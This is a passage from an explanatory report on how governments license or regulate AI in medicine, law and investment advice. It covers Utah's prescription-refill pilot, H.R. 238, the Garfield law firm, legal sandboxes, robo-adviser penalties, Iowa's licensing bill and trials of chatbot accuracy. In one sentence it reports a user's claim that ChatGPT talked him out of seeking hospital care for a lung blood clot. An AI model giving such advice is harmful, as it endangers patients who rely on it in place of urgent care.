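Doctronic's public terms stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited most claims to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing both protections for prescription renewals, because the software was in effect exercising a doctor's judgment. Without that change, the terms could have defeated the right to sue that the agreement preserved. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) reports that Doctronic also bought a malpractice policy that covers the AI.

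The state's medical board learned of the pilot only after it had started. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for its immediate suspension, arguing that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined, pointing out that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. The American College of Physicians (2026) later urged the board to press for continued physician oversight.

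Critics also objected that the software does not see a patient's full medical record. Officials answered in the May memorandum that emergency doctors and telehealth services often prescribe without one, and that a Utah pharmacist may supply an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. The comparison is only partly convincing, as the officials conceded. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and missing records matter most in the long-term treatment that Doctronic handles. The officials recommended asking, but not requiring, patients to share their records. They also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and adding questions about bleeding before any renewal of three drugs that prevent blood clots.

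Utah has since expanded the experiment. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, listed further pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large Utah health systems have signed on. In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, officials asked for help with about 40 new proposals.

### The federal prescribing bill

Utah can waive only its own laws, and federal law also limits prescribing to state-licensed practitioners. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates drugs and medical devices, has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

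Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act, in January 2025 to remove this obstacle. Under the bill, an AI system would count as a prescriber if a state had authorized it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized it as a device. The bill does not specify who pays for a wrong prescription, so state malpractice and product law would decide. The bill has no results to assess, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

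### An AI law firm in England

England and Wales reserve much less legal work than American states. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities, including appearing in court, conducting litigation and preparing certain property and probate documents. Anyone may give legal advice, although only a qualified person may use the title "solicitor". An unlicensed builder of "Tenant Lawyer" could therefore lawfully tell an English tenant which defence applies, but could not conduct the tenant's case.

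Garfield needed authorization because it conducts cases. Its software helps small businesses recover debts of up to £10,000, from a reminder letter to a claim in court. When the Solicitors Regulation Authority announced its approval in May 2025, it said it had examined how the firm would check its work, keep client information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. The software may not suggest case law, because language models tend to invent it, and it must get the client's approval before each step. Named solicitors are responsible for its output, and the firm must carry insurance.

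The authority thus licensed a firm with accountable people, not the software. It published no error rate with the approval, so the decision is evidence about the firm's safeguards but not the software's accuracy.

### Legal sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, officials relax a rule for selected businesses and monitor the results. Utah's Supreme Court opened one for legal services in 2020, separate from the AI office's programme. It let companies with nonlawyer owners, and services provided without a lawyer, apply to operate.

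Applicants do not have to match a lawyer's work. Nathanael Player, who directs the Utah courts' self-help centre, described the standard as whether a service is "better than the absolute nothing that people currently have available to them" (Butler, 2026, *How AI-powered access to justice is impacting unauthorized practice of law regulations*). The regulators check whether customers get a wrong result, lose rights through bad advice or buy something they did not need. The provider remains responsible to the customer.

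The sandbox's public reports recorded few complaints of harm relative to the number of services provided. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because people who never learn they had a valid defence won't know to complain. Many participants also employed lawyers, so their record is of little use for judging software working alone.

Butler describes two other options that courts are considering. One is to permanently exempt legal AI tools that meet set requirements. The other is to limit unauthorized-practice rules to human conduct, so they would not cover legal AI.

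### Registered investment software

Automated investment advisers, often called robo-advisers, have the longest record. A customer answers questions about age, savings and risk tolerance, and a program chooses and manages a portfolio. This is individualized advice, so the exclusion that protected Christopher Lowe's newsletters does not apply, and the company must register with the SEC or a state.

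A registered company must disclose its business, fees and conflicts of interest and act in its clients' best interest, but registration does not test the program. In 2017 SEC staff advised these companies to explain how their algorithms work, ask enough questions to give suitable advice, and test their code. The company answers for errors mainly to the SEC, because the federal law gives customers only a narrow right to sue.

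The SEC has used these powers. In 2018 Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty over a tax-saving feature. It had told clients that it would monitor their accounts for trades that can cancel the tax benefit, but such trades occurred in at least 31% of the enrolled accounts. In 2021 the SEC reported deficiencies at nearly all the automated advisers it had examined. In 2022 three Schwab companies paid $187 million over a robo-adviser that had kept part of clients' money in cash without properly disclosing what this cost the clients.

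In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) studied a portfolio tool at an Indian brokerage. Investors who had held fewer than five stocks diversified and did better after using it, while those who had held more than ten traded more and did no better.

| Route | What officials check | Who answers for errors | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah prescription pilot | Agreement with doctors, in stages | Doctronic | High agreement in a small, company-reviewed sample |
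| H.R. 238 | The FDA reviews the product, and a state authorizes it | Left to state law | None |
| Garfield | The firm's safeguards | Named solicitors and the insured firm | No published error rate with the approval |
| Utah legal sandbox | Risk and signs of harm to customers | The provider | Few complaints |
| Robo-advisers | Disclosure and compliance, not skill | The registered company | Penalties for false or missing disclosures |

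### Bills to license AI as a practitioner

Some legislators want permanent licences in place of temporary waivers. *The AI Clinical Services Act*, a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a conservative think tank, treats advanced AI as a clinical service that states should license rather than prohibit. Legislators in Iowa and Idaho introduced similar bills in March 2026.

Iowa's *House Study Bill 766* would license the company that operates the system. It ranks systems by independence, from those that only advise up to "fully autonomous" AI that can diagnose and prescribe without human supervision. For a top-level license, a company would have to meet safety benchmarks set at or above the performance of a reasonably prudent human clinician. It would also need a named medical director, malpractice insurance equal to a human specialist's, and a bond of at least $50,000. Owners of 10% or more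 would have to submit fingerprints.

A patient who reasonably relied on a licensed system would have the same kind of legal relationship with the company as with a doctor, so the patient could sue the company for malpractice. But damages for pain and suffering would be capped during the first, provisional licence, unless the company had been grossly negligent or worse.

The bill favours applicants in several ways. Only one of the new board's eleven members would have to be a physician. If the board missed its deadline, usually ninety days, the applicant would receive a temporary licence after swearing that it met the requirements. Any rule that materially narrowed what licensed systems may do would need a two-thirds vote and substantial evidence of risk to patients.

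The bill would mostly not cover general chatbots, because it exempts systems that supply information or advise on prevention and stable long-term conditions. The exemption no longer applies when someone reasonably relies on advice about a critical, urgent condition in place of a clinician's judgment. Scott Winters, who says ChatGPT talked him out of going to hospital with a blood clot in his lungs, could argue that the exemption does not apply to his case. OpenAI would reply that it warns users against such reliance in its terms.

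Dennis Tibben, a lobbyist for an Iowa physicians' group, told Iowa Public Radio (2026) that a trained human should remain as a safety check. BillTrack50's *IA HSB766* (2026) lists the Iowa bill as in committee since 18 March. FastDemocracy's *H 945* (2026) shows no action on the Idaho bill since its referral to a committee on 25 March.

### What an examination assumes

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect given a medical licence to a non-human. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Bressman and other experts accept AI prescribing but want standards comparable to those for doctors.

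Copying doctors' licensing standards for AI systems is difficult because a licensing examination tests only a sample of what a doctor needs to know. The board infers the rest from years of training, and assumes that the doctor will know about as much next year. Doctors also have reason to be careful because they could lose their careers.

A company may replace its model several times a year, and can change the system's behaviour in an afternoon by rewriting the system prompt, so a system that passed a test in March may behave differently with a patient in June. The system also has no livelihood to lose, although the company does. The Iowa bill's maximum fine of $1,000 a day for each violation would worry a start-up more than one of the largest technology companies.

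To deal with updates, the bill would require companies to keep an unalterable copy of every version for two years, including its internal settings and prompt instructions. An investigator could then see whether the model or an instruction-writer's change had hurt a patient. But companies would have to show only once a year that the system still met the benchmarks, so a harmful update could run for months.

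Repeated testing is one way to address the objection. A board could test each new version of a model on thousands of cases before release, whereas it cannot examine a doctor every week. This testing would reveal more about average performance than any human examination does, and it would matter more because an error in one version can affect every patient who uses it. The main weaknesses are that developers may train a model on similar questions and that test cases may not resemble what real patients type.

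Utah officials listed four possible long-term systems in their slides. One would imitate a doctor's path, with training that the FDA evaluates, a "digital residency" that the state monitors, and discipline by the licensing division. Another would monitor a model for changes in performance throughout its life.

### What a model can do alone

AI systems now do better than many doctors on test cases. Microsoft AI reported one such comparison in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), based on a study in *Science*. Its system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

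The gap is too large to dismiss easily, but the physicians were generalists, and specialists would normally handle the journal's cases. A simulated case also supplies accurate information whenever the doctor or system asks for it, whereas real patients forget, misunderstand and leave things out.

Doctronic's evidence is narrower and comes from its own researchers, who compared the company's software with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Agreement does not prove that either the software or the clinician was right.

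### What people get out of it

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford-led team (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios from a set of ten. They asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The team randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots or to a control group that could use any source.

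Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3% on average. People who used the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group.

The conversations help explain the gap, since users often left out important details and sometimes ignored a correct suggestion. Patients simulated by other models did better than real people, so a board that tested a chatbot on simulated patients could overrate it.

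The trial is limited mainly because its participants were not ill and its models, such as GPT-4o, date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions. But the result shows why an exam score cannot replace a test with users.

The Oxford trial also shows why instructions matter. Its chatbots had no special instructions for drawing out a patient's history, whereas Doctronic's software works through a fixed list of questions. The volunteer's eviction file would do the same for a tenant who does not know which facts matter. The trial did not test whether such questions close the gap, so further trials would have to.

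The evidence from courts mostly concerns how much people use AI. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. Software that detects AI writing makes mistakes, and the share does not measure the quality of the filings.

The France-based researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about invented citations and similar AI errors. It has more than 1,000 entries, many involving people without lawyers. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of AI-assisted filings without such errors. Graciela Dela Torre's many filings against Nippon Life suggest that AI-assisted litigation can also burden opponents and courts.

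### Harm from unlicensed advisers

Research on human advisers gives little support to the idea that only lawyers can advise safely. *Contesting Professionalism* (Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson, 2003) compared solicitors with nonlawyers at advice agencies that did publicly funded legal work in England and Wales. Independent reviewers of the case files generally rated the nonlawyers' work higher, and specialization predicted quality better than professional status did. But the agencies were selected and supervised, so the finding does not extend to everyone who sets up as an adviser.

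*Protecting the Profession or the Public?* (Rhode and Ricca, 2014) reports a survey of American officials who enforce the ban on unauthorized practice of law. About two-thirds could not recall a case of serious public harm in the past year, but victims may not report harm, and bad immigration advice can be very harmful. Some unlicensed "notarios" have exploited the fact that a *notario* in Latin America is a senior lawyer. Clients have lost their chance to stay in the United States after paying them for worthless applications.

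### Prices and quality

In the studies reviewed by a White House report, *Occupational Licensing* (2015), stricter rules were associated with higher prices in nine of eleven studies and with better quality in only two of twelve. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) examined states that let nurse practitioners work and prescribe more independently of doctors. Stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3% to 16%, with no detectable improvement in infant mortality or malpractice insurance costs.

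Licensing has sometimes saved lives. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) compared American states and cities that began to license midwives at different dates between 1900 and 1940, and estimated that licensing cut maternal deaths by about 7%. Untrained midwives could spread fatal infections at the time, and licensing addressed that danger directly by requiring basic training and hygiene.

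These studies suggest that a licence does the most good where it prevents a specific, serious error, and that further requirements mainly raise prices. For AI, the equivalent would be a test for particular dangerous mistakes, such as giving the wrong instructions for stopping an epilepsy drug. A company like Doctronic can afford a bond, insurance and a medical director, but a volunteer who improves a chatbot's instructions for free could not supply them.

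### People who get no professional help

*Brief for Rebecca L. Sandefur and 31 Scholars as Amici Curiae* (Sandefur, 2026) collects figures on unmet legal need in support of Upsolve's petition to the Supreme Court. Low-income Americans get no help, or not enough, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. A survey of more than 10,000 people led to an estimate of 260 million such problems a year, of which 120 million go unresolved. Creditors brought 4.7 million debt cases in 2022, and more than 90% of defendants had no lawyer. In New York, 88% of those sued over consumer debts in 2018 and 2019 did not respond.

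The scholars wrote for one side, and much of the data is self-reported. Lawyers also could not have solved every unresolved problem. The New York figure is firmer, since people who don't answer a lawsuit usually lose it.

The Utah memorandum reports that 9.7% of American adults lack a regular primary care provider according to federal surveys, and about 25% according to a survey by KFF, a health research organization. It also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take medicines as prescribed. Doctronic can help only when patients miss their medicines because a prescription has expired.

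"Better than nothing" is a more persuasive test for some kinds of work than for others. A New Yorker who ignores a debt lawsuit will probably be ordered to pay the full amount claimed, so even a mediocre answer from a chatbot is unlikely to make matters much worse. A sick person without a chatbot may still search the web, call a relative or go to hospital. A wrong answer about chest pain can be worse than none, and in the Oxford trial, people who used their own sources did as well as those with a chatbot.
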